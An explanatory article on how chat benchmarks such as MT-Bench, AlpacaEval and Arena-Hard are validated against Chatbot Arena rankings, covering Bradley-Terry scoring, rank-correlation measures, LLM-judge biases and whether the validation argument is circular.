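# Validating chat benchmarks by their correlation with human preference rankings

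## Chat benchmarks, the Arena ranking and what validation means

A chat benchmark is a fixed set of open-ended prompts, such as requests to draft a letter or explain an idea, with an automatic procedure for scoring language models' answers. Developers use these benchmarks to compare chatbots, or successive versions of one chatbot, without paying people to read thousands of replies. MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are among the best known. Their makers usually validate them by showing that they rank models in much the same order as Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one.

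### Scoring answers that have no key

Many older benchmarks work like a multiple-choice exam. MMLU, a large collection of such questions on school and university subjects, has one correct letter per question, so a short program can mark the answers. Answers to open-ended prompts can't be marked this way. One MT-Bench item asks for an engaging travel blog post about a trip to Hawaii, and then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Such a program can check the first letter of each sentence but not whether the post is engaging, and thousands of quite different posts would deserve full marks. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) adds that traditional metrics, which measure how closely an answer resembles a reference answer, are ineffective here too.

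Zheng and colleagues also had evidence that exam-style tests miss changes that a chat benchmark detects. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a model with no training as an assistant, on about 3,000 high-quality conversations. Its MMLU score barely moved, from 35.2 to 37.3, while its MT-Bench score rose from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10. The model knew about as much as before but had become far better at answering people, or at least at answering in a style that scored well. Zheng and colleagues describe the change as learning a preferred style.

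Human raters are the obvious way to score such answers, but they are slow and expensive. The substitute is an LLM judge, a language model that receives the prompt, one or more answers, and grading instructions. In single-answer grading, the judge gives each answer a mark, typically out of ten. In pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two answers or declares a tie. Single-answer grading is inexpensive to run, but it can miss small differences, and the marks may shift when the benchmark's maker changes the judge. Pairwise comparison detects smaller differences, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, so twenty models make 190 pairs. Several benchmarks therefore compare every tested model with one fixed reference model, which reduces the work for twenty models to twenty sets of comparisons. Each model's score is its win rate against the reference.

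LLM judges have faults of their own. When Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 two similar answers and then swapped their order, it gave a consistent verdict in only 65% of cases, and Claude-v1 did so in 24%. The usual remedy is to run each comparison in both orders and count a contradiction as a tie. Judges can also reward padding. The same team took 23 answers containing a numbered list and added a reworded copy of the list, which gave no new information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so about 9% of the time. On ten mathematics questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 judgments, but in only 3 of 20 when it could consult a solution it had written independently. These percentages come from 2023 judges and are out of date, but the faults still matter because makers design benchmarks around them.

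### Five benchmarks

MT-Bench has 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, including roleplay and mathematics. GPT-4 rates the answer at each turn out of ten, and a model's score is the average of the 160 ratings.

AlpacaEval uses 805 single-turn instructions. A judge compares each answer with a reference model's, and a later version of the benchmark corrects the win rate for answer length.

Arena, the organisation behind the voting site, created Arena-Hard by filtering 200,000 of the site's user queries down to 500 demanding ones, most of them technical. A judge compares each answer with GPT-4-0314's, seeing the pair in both orders, and rates it on a five-step scale from much better to much worse.

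WildBench draws about a thousand difficult tasks from logs of real conversations between users and chatbots, and gives the judge a checklist written for each task.

Unlike the other benchmarks, MixEval matches questions that people ask on the web with similar questions from existing benchmarks, so that each has a known answer. The paper also cites correlation with the Arena ranking as evidence that the benchmark is valid.

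### From votes to scores

An academic group called LMSYS launched Chatbot Arena in 2023. The project later became a company, changed its name to LMArena and is now called Arena. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes how a visitor types any prompt and sees answers from two randomly drawn, unnamed models side by side. The visitor votes for one of them, presses "tie" or "both are bad", or keeps chatting until a winner emerges. The models' names appear only after the vote. Conversations in the early data averaged 1.3 turns. By January 2024 the site had gathered about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, with 77% of conversations in English. Arena now counts more than 82 million votes across its rankings, which also cover images, video and code.

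Arena's *FAQ* limits the official ranking to votes that users cast while the models are still anonymous. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* adds that the company discards conversations in which a user tries to make a model reveal its identity, reduces the share of very common prompts, and excludes users whose votes seem arbitrary. Since May 2026, Arena has also counted votes from a setting in which the site turns a tenth of ordinary one-model chats into blind comparisons. These votes involve longer and harder prompts, and they showed two new biases, one towards the answer on the left and one towards models from the company whose model had answered earlier in the chat. Arena now estimates and removes both biases.

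No visitor sees all the models, so the site needs a way to turn scattered pairwise results into one list. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Each language model gets a single number for its strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

If the two strengths are equal, the probability is 50%, and it approaches 100% as a increases relative to b. To fit the model, a computer searches for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. This gives A and C scores that can be compared even if voters never compared them directly, as long as both were compared with B. The model assumes that strength lies on a single scale, so it can't represent voters preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

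The site first used Elo ratings, the chess system, in which each game nudges the two players' ratings up or down. That suits players who improve or decline, but it makes the result depend on the order of the games, and a fixed version of a language model does not change between votes. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) announced the switch to Bradley-Terry in December of that year, citing more stable ratings and precise confidence intervals. Many people still call the Arena score an Elo, and it still has the look of one, because the site rescales the strengths to the range familiar from chess. On the chess scale the formula becomes

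P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400)),

where the gap is A's score minus B's. A lead of 20 points then means that A wins about 53% of its decided comparisons with B, and a lead of 100 points about 64%. (In LMArena's *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, the rescaling is multiplication by 400 and addition of 1,000. That matches the chess scale only if the strengths are in powers of ten; with the natural exponential of the first formula, 100 points would come to about 56%.) On either reading, a gap that looks large on a leaderboard can leave the lower model winning more than a third of the time.

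Some pairs of models are compared more often than others, partly because the site shows new and leading models more. The fit corrects for this by giving less weight to votes on frequent pairings. The policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* requires at least 1,000 votes before a model is listed. Each score has a confidence interval, and Arena reports both a model's raw rank and the range of ranks consistent with the intervals. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Outsiders can check the arithmetic because LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the code behind the rankings, is open source and the company releases a portion of the votes. Human votes were the only input until July 2026, when the site began posting provisional scores for new models that don't yet have enough votes. These scores come from a reward model, a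 program that Arena trained on past votes to predict new ones.

Voters, like LLM judges, may favour an answer for its style. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang's *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* adjusts for this with style control, which adds style terms to the same regression. The fit uses a − b + γz in place of a − b, where z stands for the differences between the two answers in length, headers, bold text and lists, and γ for the estimated effect of each on voters. Length had the largest effect. Li and colleagues acknowledge that if longer answers are often better, for instance because they show their reasoning, the regression may attribute some real quality to style. Arena publishes the text ranking both with and without the adjustment, so "the Arena ranking" can mean either list.

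### Validity and its criterion

Psychologists cannot observe intelligence or extraversion directly, so they have to argue that a test for either trait is valid, meaning that its scores measure that trait. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, apply this idea to language models. They define construct validity as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about the phenomenon of interest. On this definition, a benchmark is valid for a particular claim, so the same score could be good evidence that people will like a model's answers but poor evidence that the answers are true.

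One way to validate a test is to compare it with a criterion, an outside measure that people already accept. Suppose a psychologist gives patients a questionnaire for depression and has clinicians interview them the same week. If the questionnaire identifies the same patients that the clinicians diagnose, it has concurrent validity, which means it agrees with a criterion measured at about the same time. A test has predictive validity if it agrees with a criterion measured later, as when admissions scores predict students' grades the following year.

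Makers of chat benchmarks usually defend them by claiming concurrent validity, with the Arena ranking as the criterion. They take models that already have both a benchmark score and an Arena score and compare the two orders. Developers want something closer to prediction, since they mostly run the benchmark on models that have no Arena votes yet.

Psychologists ask for discriminant validity as well as agreement with a criterion. Discriminant validity is evidence that a test does not agree equally well with measures of different things. For example, a questionnaire that correlated as closely with income as with the diagnosis of depression would be suspect as a measure of depression. Bean and colleagues combine the two requirements, writing that findings should correlate "with, and only with, tests for similar phenomena".

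### Two kinds of agreement

"Agreement with humans" has two meanings in this literature, and readers can easily mistake evidence of one for evidence of the other. The first is agreement on single answers, which Zheng and colleagues define as the probability that two randomly chosen judges of different types give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. The second is agreement on the ranking of models, which means that the benchmark's scores, averaged over all its prompts, put the models in the same order as the human votes do.

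A judge can often disagree with people on single answers and still rank models as they do, or usually agree with them and rank models differently. Suppose people prefer model A to model B on 60% of prompts, and an LLM judge reverses the human verdict at random 30% of the time. Agreement on single answers is only 70%, but A still wins 54% of the judge's verdicts (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3), so with enough prompts the benchmark will rank A first, as people do. Now suppose people prefer A on only 52% of prompts, and the judge disagrees with them on just 5%, always by choosing B where people chose A. Agreement is 95%, but A's win rate falls to 47% and the benchmark ranks B first. Random errors average out over many prompts, but errors that consistently favor one model can reverse a ranking even when they are rare.

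The usual measures of agreement between rankings are Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau. Both run from −1, when one ranking is the reverse of the other, to 1, when the two are identical. Suppose the Arena ranks five models in the order A, B, C, D, E, and a benchmark ranks them A, C, B, D, E.

| Model | Arena rank | Benchmark rank | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
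| C | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Spearman's rho uses the difference between each model's two ranks. With n models and no ties, it equals 1 − 6S / (n(n² − 1)), where S is the sum of the squared differences. Here n is 5 and S is 2, so rho is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. Kendall's tau uses the order of each pair of models. Five models make ten pairs, and the two rankings agree on the order of nine and disagree on one, so tau is (9 − 1)/10, or 0.8. Because the two measures can give different values for the same rankings, a rho from one paper is not comparable with a tau from another.

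Neither coefficient uses the scores behind the ranks. Rho would be 0.9 whether B and C were 2 points apart on the Arena or 100. It would also be 0.9 if the benchmark had swapped A and B instead, and so ranked the wrong model first.

### The argument in premises

When Arena presented Arena-Hard in 2024, its team was candid about the reasoning. They described benchmarks as a cheap, lightweight proxy for more expensive evaluations, and in their tests they took the Bradley-Terry scores from human votes as "ground truth", on the grounds that Arena-Hard and the length-corrected AlpacaEval were both on offer as inexpensive alternatives to the Arena. A modest claim follows from this if the statistics hold up, namely that the benchmark forecasts where a model would land on the Arena. Developers who quote a benchmark score as a sign of progress normally mean more than that, and for the larger claim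 the argument needs every one of these steps:

1. The Arena ranking is a sound measure of how well models answer people's open-ended requests, because it rests on a great many blind votes by people on prompts of their own.
2. The benchmark ranks models in nearly the same order as the Arena does.
3. A test that ranks models in nearly the same order as a sound measure is itself a sound measure of the same thing, and remains one for models outside the original comparison.

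Conclusion: if one model scores higher than another on the benchmark, that is good evidence that it answers people's open-ended requests better.

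## The case for correlation with human votes

Defenders of chat benchmarks can argue that a developer only needs Arena-Hard or AlpacaEval to predict which models people will prefer, at a fraction of the cost of asking them, and not to certify that a model is good. This narrower claim still makes a good argument, and the obvious way to check it is to compare the benchmark's predictions with what people chose. The earliest evidence of this kind concerned single answers.

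### GPT-4 and human raters

Zheng and colleagues tested how often an LLM judge picks the answer that a person would pick. They collected answers to the 80 MT-Bench questions from six models, ranging from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B. GPT-4 judged every pair of answers, and 58 human raters, mostly graduate students, judged some of them. Each rater covered at least 20 questions, and together they cast about 3,000 votes. On first-turn answers, GPT-4 agreed with a human rater 85% of the time, while two human raters agreed with each other 81% of the time. On second-turn answers, the figures were 85% and 82%.

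A program can agree with people more often than they agree among themselves because individual raters have quirks and lapses. Suppose each rater sides with the majority on 90% of questions and departs from it at random on the rest. Two raters will then agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), whereas a judge that always sided with the majority would agree with any one rater 90% of the time. An agreement rate of 85% fits a judge that usually sides with the majority, which is how Zheng and colleagues interpret it.

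These percentages cover only the comparisons in which both judges named a winner. On the first turn, that leaves out more than a third of the comparisons between GPT-4 and people, including those where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the two answers swapped places. When the omitted comparisons are included, with GPT-4's changed verdicts counted as ties, agreement drops to 66% between GPT-4 and people and 63% between people, compared with 33% for random guessing. GPT-4 therefore predicts a rater's verdict about as well as another rater does, but neither predicts it especially well. Agreement between GPT-4 and people also depended on which models were compared, rising from about 70% to nearly 100% as the difference between the two models' win rates grew.

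When a rater disagreed with GPT-4, the team showed the rater GPT-4's judgment. Raters called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Defenders can take this as a sign that some disagreement came from raters' mistakes, although people may also defer to a confident explanation.

Zheng and colleagues then repeated the test on 3,000 votes from the Arena, where GPT-4 agreed with the voters 87% of the time excluding ties and 64% including them. Each Arena vote comes from one visitor, so there is no rate of agreement between people to compare with these figures. They also plotted each model's average win rate according to GPT-4 and according to people, and the two curves were close. Makers of later benchmarks relied mainly on this kind of win-rate comparison, since their users want to rank models and care little about individual verdicts.

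### Benchmarks as forecasts

LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, the April 2024 post that introduced Arena-Hard, makes the case most plainly by describing a benchmark for choosing between models as "a forecast for true long-run performance".

Suppose a lab has saved twenty versions of a model during training and wants to release the one that users will like best. Ni, Xue and colleagues (2024) estimate in *MixEval* that evaluating one model with human votes costs about $2,936, assuming five cents a vote, so evaluating all twenty would cost nearly $59,000. Running Arena-Hard costs about $20 per model, or $400 in total. The lab can run the benchmark on every version and send only the two or three highest-scoring ones to human voters, whose votes will show whether the benchmark ranked them in the right order.

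If the claim is only that the benchmark predicts the Arena ranking, the argument doesn't need the first of the three premises set out earlier, because someone can want to predict the Arena ranking even if the Arena isn't a sound measure of anything. The argument still needs the other two premises, that the two rankings agree and that they will keep agreeing for models nobody has voted on yet.

Defenders also use the correlation to answer complaints about how the benchmarks work. LLM judges may favour long answers, and 500 technical prompts may be very unlike the requests chatbots usually get. But a forecast doesn't have to reach its result the way voters do, so on this view such faults matter only if they make the forecast wrong, which would lower the correlation. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, reason this way about judges that favour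 their own answers, writing that the bias "should manifest as lower alignment with human preferences". The correlation is thus supposed to reveal even problems that nobody has thought to look for, though it can only reveal biases that the voters don't share.

Ni and colleagues give three reasons for using the Arena as the criterion: its users make a wide range of requests of their own, individual voters' errors average out over many votes, and the supply of new prompts makes it harder for a model to do well by having seen the test. In a footnote, they concede that the Arena is "not the sole indicator of real-world human preferences" and say they rely on it because the field treats it as one of its gold standards.

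Other developers use the Arena with reservations. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, call it a "silver standard". They suspect that its voters attend more to surface features than to factual accuracy, but they use it because it is the largest public human evaluation. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *WildBench*, complain that the Arena's data lack transparency and that it can't test every model on the same prompts, but they still describe comparison with its ratings as the best available way to relate their scores to human ones. Relying on an imperfect standard is defensible, since the clinicians' diagnoses used to validate a depression questionnaire are imperfect too. A developer who rejects the Arena also has to say which other large body of human judgments should replace it.

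### Why rank correlation is a weak test

Li and colleagues agree that a benchmark should predict human preference, but they think Spearman's rho is a poor way to check whether it does. Rho treats every rank as exact, but both rankings come from limited samples, and two models may be so close that a fresh set of prompts would swap them. Rho also ignores whether the benchmark gave nearly conclusive evidence that one model beat another or barely any evidence either way.

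Three other proposed measures all use bootstrapping, which means drawing a random sample from the benchmark's existing judgments, with repeats allowed, and recalculating every model's score. After 100 rounds, the spread of each model's recalculated scores gives its 95% confidence interval.

Separability is the share of model pairs whose intervals don't overlap. A benchmark with low separability can't tell most models apart.

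Agreement with confidence intervals, or confidence agreement for short, is the average score over the pairs of models that the Arena separates. A pair scores +1 if the benchmark also separates the two models and puts them in the same order, −1 if it separates them in the opposite order, and 0 if it can't separate them.

The pair rank Brier score adapts a measure from weather forecasting. For each pair of models, the bootstrapped scores imply a probability p that the first model is better. The outcome o is 1 if the Arena ranks the first model higher and 0 if it ranks the second higher. The score is the average of (p − o)² over all pairs, so lower is better, and a benchmark that gave every pair a probability of 0.5 would score 0.25.

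An example shows how the measures can disagree. Suppose the Arena clearly ranks model A above B and B above C, and three invented benchmarks give these models the following scores.

| | Benchmark X | Benchmark Y | Benchmark Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of A | 60 ± 2 | 60 ± 9 | 55 ± 2 |
| Score of B | 55 ± 2 | 55 ± 9 | 60 ± 2 |
| Score of C | 40 ± 2 | 40 ± 9 | 40 ± 2 |
| Spearman's rho | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
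| Separability | 100% | 33% | 100% |
| Confidence agreement | 100% | 33% | 33% |
| Brier score | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.33 |

X and Y both have a perfect rho, but Y's intervals are so wide that they separate only A from C. Z is as decisive as X but ranks A and B in the wrong order. Y and Z both have a confidence agreement of 1/3. Y has one pair right and two undecided, which is (1 + 0 + 0)/3, while Z has two right and one wrong, which is (1 + 1 − 1)/3.

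The Brier score distinguishes Y from Z. Y's scores imply a 78% chance that A is better than B, so the penalty for that pair is 0.22², or about 0.05. The other two pairs add almost nothing, and the average is 0.02. Z's scores imply near certainty that B is better than A, so its penalty for that pair is close to 1. Its average is 0.33, worse than the 0.25 it would get by giving even odds on every pair. LMSYS wanted the measure to make this distinction because it considers an uncertain benchmark better for developers than a confidently wrong one.

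### Arena-Hard on twenty models

Li and colleagues designed Arena-Hard to separate models, and most of that work went into choosing prompts. Software first sorted the 200,000 Arena prompts into about 4,000 topics. GPT-4-Turbo then gave each prompt a point for each of seven qualities, such as asking for something specific or requiring knowledge of a field. They threw out prompts with fewer than six points and topics that averaged fewer than five, then drew two prompts from each of 250 of the remaining topics. The sorting cost about $500, a one-off expense.

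They then compared Arena-Hard, length-controlled AlpacaEval and MT-Bench on 20 leading models, measuring each benchmark against the Arena's 13 April 2024 ranking from English-language votes.

| | Arena-Hard | Length-controlled AlpacaEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman's rho | 93.2% | 91.9% | 89.9% |
| Kendall's tau | 80.0% | 77.9% | 64.2% |
| Confidence agreement | 90.9% | 82.5% | 26.6% |
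| Separability | 87.4% | 83.2% | 22.6% |
| Brier score | 0.069 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Cost per model | $20 | $10 | $10 |

(Correlations appear here as percentages, as in the original, so 93.2% is a rho of 0.932.)

The three benchmarks have similar values of Spearman's rho, but MT-Bench has much lower confidence agreement because it separated so few pairs of models. Of the 190 pairs among twenty models, the Arena separated 163 (85.8%) and MT-Bench separated 43 (22.6%). Even if MT-Bench had ordered all 43 as the Arena did, its confidence agreement could have been at most about 26%, which is roughly what it scored. MT-Bench therefore almost never contradicted the Arena with confidence. With only 160 graded answers per model, its scores usually couldn't show which of two models was better, much like those of benchmark Y.

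AlpacaEval separated nearly as many pairs as Arena-Hard but had the worst Brier score of the three benchmarks, which suggests that it makes confident mistakes more often. A developer who looked only at confidence agreement would miss this.

(The paper describes confidence agreement as an average over all pairs. That can't be how the team calculated it, since the Arena itself separated only 85.8% of pairs and no benchmark could then have reached 90.9%. The definition in the LMSYS post, which counts only the pairs that the Arena separates, fits the numbers.)

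The paper and the earlier post also show that a small difference in rho means little. MT-Bench had a rho of 0.913 and AlpacaEval 0.908 in the post, but MT-Bench has 0.899 and AlpacaEval 0.919 in the paper. Their order reversed even though both documents list the same 20 models and use the Arena ranking from the same day.

Perhaps the best evidence for the cheap-predictor defence is a comparison LMSYS made with human votes. The team drew 20,000 votes at random from Arena comparisons among the same 20 models and checked how well they predicted the order in the full data. The sample had a Brier score of 0.08, and Arena-Hard had 0.07. The difference is too small to show that the benchmark is better, but a few hours of automatic judging, at $25 per model according to the post, did about as well as 20,000 human votes. The financial saving is smaller than Ni and colleagues' estimate suggests. At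 five cents each, the votes would cost $1,000, while running Arena-Hard on all 20 models would cost $500. Speed probably matters more to a developer, who would otherwise have to wait for enough people to vote.

A chat benchmark with a strong LLM judge can still fail to correlate well with the Arena, and the choice of prompts makes a large difference. Li and colleagues scored the same 20 models on two random sets of 500 Arena prompts and got rhos of 0.647 and 0.725, against 0.947 for Arena-Hard under the same conditions. They found a similar gap with prompts from WildChat, a large collection of conversations between users and ChatGPT. A filtered set of those prompts had a rho of 0.915, compared with 0.455 for a random set.

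Arena-Hard's best-known figure, the 98.6% agreement in the paper's abstract, comes from a different comparison than the one in the table. In that comparison, both rankings had style control and the Arena ranking covered only hard English prompts. The agreement also changes with a different judge.

### Correlations claimed at release

AlpacaEval, WildBench and MixEval all reported high correlations with human votes in the spring and early summer of 2024. WildBench's main figure is a Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores fit a straight line.

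| Benchmark | Date of paper | Claimed correlation with the Arena | Models compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length-controlled AlpacaEval | April 2024 | 0.98 (Spearman) | 38 |
| WildBench, strongest models | June 2024 | 0.98 (Pearson) | 6 |
| WildBench, all models | June 2024 | 0.978 (Spearman), 0.973 (Pearson) | 14 |
| MixEval | June 2024 | 0.93 ("ranking correlation") | those with scores on both |
| MixEval-Hard, a harder subset | June 2024 | 0.96 ("ranking correlation") | those with scores on both |

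These figures are based on models and Arena rankings from the first half of 2024, so they don't measure the benchmarks' accuracy on current models.

Length-controlled AlpacaEval is a good example of how makers use the correlation to decide whether a change is an improvement. The original AlpacaEval rewarded length so heavily that one GPT-4 model's win rate went from 22.9% when its makers' prompt asked for concise answers to 64.3% when it asked for detail. Dubois and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts the judge's verdict from three things:

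P(judge prefers the tested model) = logistic(model + length + instruction)

The model term is the difference in quality between the tested model and the reference model. The length term depends on how much longer one answer is than the other, and the instruction term accounts for some prompts being harder for the reference model. The logistic function turns the sum of these terms into a probability. After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and recalculate the win rate, as though both answers were equally long. The range of win rates for the same GPT-4 model then narrowed to 41.9–51.6%.

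Correcting for length also raised the correlation with the Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. This result is encouraging for defenders, because fixing a known fault brought the benchmark closer to human rankings. The statistical support is thin, however, with a p-value of 0.07. If the correction had no real effect, chance would still produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time.

Lin and colleagues got the opposite result on their 14 models, where the length correction lowered AlpacaEval's rho with the Arena from 0.960 to 0.924. They used a different Arena ranking, based on hard English prompts, so the two findings don't strictly conflict. But published rhos for the corrected benchmark range from 0.98 to 0.881, which Li and colleagues reported against an Arena ranking with style control. That spread of about 0.10 is more than twice the 0.04 gain from the length correction.

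WildBench's headline correlation was calculated from only six top models. Lin and colleagues defend this choice by pointing out that new models will mostly compete with the current leaders, so a benchmark's accuracy near the top matters more for future use. That reasoning is sensible, but it leaves a very small sample. On the same six models, Arena-Hard's Pearson correlation was 0.909 and length-controlled AlpacaEval's was 0.892.

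MixEval also supports the case for correlation. Its questions have known answers, so its score doesn't depend on how an LLM judge rates writing style, and it still ranked models much as the voters did. Ni and colleagues attribute this agreement to the range of its questions. Among the existing benchmarks they examined, 10 of 13 general ones correlated with the Arena above 0.5, compared with only 1 of 8 limited to a single field.

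### The practice since 2025

Researchers still use the Arena in this way, including for methods that don't rely on fixed sets of prompts. *League of LLMs* (2025) proposes that models evaluate one another, with no fixed benchmark and no human scoring. As evidence of "external validity", it cites a rho of 0.71 with the Arena's mathematics ranking, alongside correlations with several exam-style tests. *Model Consistency as a Cheap yet Predictive Proxy for LLM Elo Scores* (2025) goes further and aims solely to predict Arena scores. It scores a model by how consistently that model judges contests between other models, and reports a Pearson correlation of 0.91 with the model's own Arena score, though the correlation is far lower among the strongest models.

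*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026), which studies how the choice of reference model affects a benchmark's ranking, uses the Arena's text leaderboard as the "human ranking". Its correlations are much weaker than those of 2024, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.480.

*JudgeArena* (August 2026) tests more directly whether LLM judges can replace human voters. It has an LLM judge decide 2,000 comparisons that Arena users had already voted on, then fits one set of scores for 20 models to the users' votes and another to the judge's verdicts. With the default judge, a model's two scores differed by 54 points on average, which the paper calls a faithful approximation. On the Elo scale used in chess, a 54-point gap gives the stronger model about a 58% chance of winning a comparison. An error of that size wouldn't much change a ranking of models that range from very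 weak to very strong, but it could easily reverse the order of two neighbours on a leaderboard.

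## The charge that the argument is circular

An argument is circular in the strict sense if one of its premises assumes its conclusion. The correlation argument would be circular in this sense if benchmark makers defined a good model as one that ranks high on the Arena, then cited the Arena ranking as proof that their benchmark identifies good models. People who call the argument circular may also mean something looser, such as that a benchmark and the Arena share so many prompts and makers that their results could hardly differ, or that the makers checked the correlation while choosing the benchmark's design. Each complaint calls for different evidence, and a developer who only wants to predict votes can ignore some of these complaints.

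### Shared prompts and shared makers

Arena-Hard is the clearest case of a benchmark that shares sources and methods with the Arena. All 500 of its prompts came from Arena users, and five of its eight authors also wrote the 2024 paper on the Arena. Arena-Hard uses the Arena's Bradley-Terry model to turn comparisons into scores, and its version of style control adjusts for the same features of an answer as the Arena's.

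In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) describe validation as confirmation by independent procedures. Suppose a teacher splits a history exam into odd and even questions and finds that both halves rank the pupils alike. That shows the exam is reliable, or gives consistent results. It doesn't show that the exam measures understanding of history, because an exam that mostly rewarded neat handwriting would pass the same check. The teacher needs a different method, such as an interview, to get evidence of validity. Campbell and Fiske treat independence as a matter of degree, and they warn that a shared method can raise the correlation between two tests. On this view, Arena-Hard's agreement with the Arena looks uncomfortably like agreement between two halves of one exam.

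Although Arena-Hard's prompts come from the Arena, its scores come from an LLM judge and the Arena's come from votes. The two rankings can therefore disagree, and with random Arena prompts, as the previous section described, they often did. Random prompts resemble the Arena's ordinary traffic more closely than Arena-Hard's do, since the filter keeps an unusual minority. In a sample of 75,000 Arena prompts, GPT-3.5-Turbo gave at least six of the seven quality points to only 18%. If the common source explained the agreement between the rankings, filtering should have lowered it.

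Li and colleagues also tested the method on prompts from another source by running BenchBuilder, the software that selected Arena-Hard's prompts, on 150,000 WildChat requests. It found 185 high-quality topics, and they drew two prompts from each of the best 125 to make Wild-Hard-Auto. This is the filtered WildChat set from the previous section, which had a rho of 0.915, compared with 0.455 for 250 random prompts.

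The percentages published for this test are consistent with a comparison of ten models, and with no other number up to twenty. Ten models make 45 pairs, of which Wild-Hard-Auto separated 39 and the random prompts separated 34. The confidence agreement implies that Wild-Hard-Auto put all 39 in the same order as the Arena, while the random prompts put 25 in the same order and 9 in the opposite one. Ten models are a small sample, so a rho of 0.915 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.67 to 0.98. The test is good evidence that a benchmark can agree with the Arena without using its prompts, but it can't rule out that Arena prompts improve agreement a little. Arena-Hard reached 0.964 on ten models, though possibly a different ten.

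Benchmarks that share even less with the Arena correlate with it about as strongly. *LiveBench* (2024), by a team unconnected with the Arena, introduces a set of questions with known answers and reports a correlation of 0.91.

| Benchmark | Arena prompts | Makers in common | Scoring | Correlation with the Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random Arena prompts | Yes | Yes | LLM judge | 0.647 and 0.725 |
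| Arena-Hard | Yes | Yes | LLM judge | 0.932 |
| Wild-Hard-Auto | No | Yes | LLM judge | 0.915 |
| MixEval | No | No | Known answers | 0.93 |
| *LiveBench* | No | No | Known answers | 0.91 |

These figures come from different sets of models and sometimes from different statistics, so small differences between them mean little. Still, the correlation doesn't rise with the amount of shared material. Sharing may inflate Arena-Hard's figure somewhat, but it probably doesn't account for most of the correlation.

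### Choosing a design by its correlation

Wild-Hard-Auto does not address another worry, because it reuses a filter that the same team had already developed. Makers of a chat benchmark choose its prompts, judge, reference model and style adjustment, and the version of the Arena ranking to compare it with. If they try several options, keep whichever agrees best with the Arena, and report the agreement on the same models they used to make that choice, the reported figure will tend to be too high, even if everyone acts in good faith.

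Suppose a team builds ten variants of a benchmark, each of which would have a correlation of 0.90 with human preference rankings if tested on an unlimited number of models. On any particular twenty models, some variants will have correlations above 0.90 and others below it by chance. If the variants' errors are independent, the highest of the ten correlations will be about 0.95. On twenty new models, that variant's correlation would average about 0.90. Variants of one benchmark share many errors, so picking the best one usually inflates the correlation by less than this.

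Machine-learning researchers guard against the problem by testing a program on data they held back while designing it. For a chat benchmark, the data to hold back are models. A ranking of 20 models provides only 20 observations, however many prompts and votes it is based on. Li and colleagues used the same 20 models for all their main results, and those results vary with the choice of Arena ranking.

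| Arena ranking used | Style control on Arena-Hard | Spearman's rho | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the wrong order, of 190 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | No | 0.932 | 0.800 | 19 |
| English hard prompts | No | 0.967 | 0.874 | 12 |
| English hard prompts, with style control | No | 0.949 | 0.853 | 14 |
| English hard prompts, with style control | Yes | 0.986 | 0.937 | 6 |

(The last column follows from tau.)

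There are sensible reasons for these comparisons. Arena-Hard consists of hard prompts, so votes on hard prompts are the closest match, and adjusting both sides for style tests whether judge and voters agree about substance. But these steps also make the criterion more like the benchmark. The abstract reports only the last row's figure, as a correlation with "human preference rankings". A reader could easily take that to mean the ordinary English leaderboard, where Arena-Hard put three times as many pairs in the wrong order.

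The judge matters even more. Against the English ranking, rho was 0.952 with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, 0.932 with GPT-4-Turbo, 0.770 with Claude 3 Opus and 0.705 with Llama 3 70B. Combining GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini raised rho to 0.965. Those two judges already agreed best with the Arena on the same 20 models, so part of the gain could be luck. But GPT-4-Turbo remained the default judge although Gemini had a higher rho, so the team didn't simply choose the judge with the highest correlation.

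*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* shows how much the choice of reference model can change a benchmark's correlation with the Arena. On the second version of Arena-Hard, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, Kendall's tau with the Arena ranged from 0.324 to 0.581 across 22 reference models. Some of this spread reflects real differences between the reference models. OpenAI's o3 was the worst because it beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts couldn't show how the others compared. Qwen3 32B had the highest tau, but the ranking it produced was only average in how well it matched the one from comparing every pair of models directly, a check that needs no human votes. Its lead in tau may therefore be partly luck. A team could avoid this problem by choosing its reference model with the vote-free check and consulting the Arena only afterwards.

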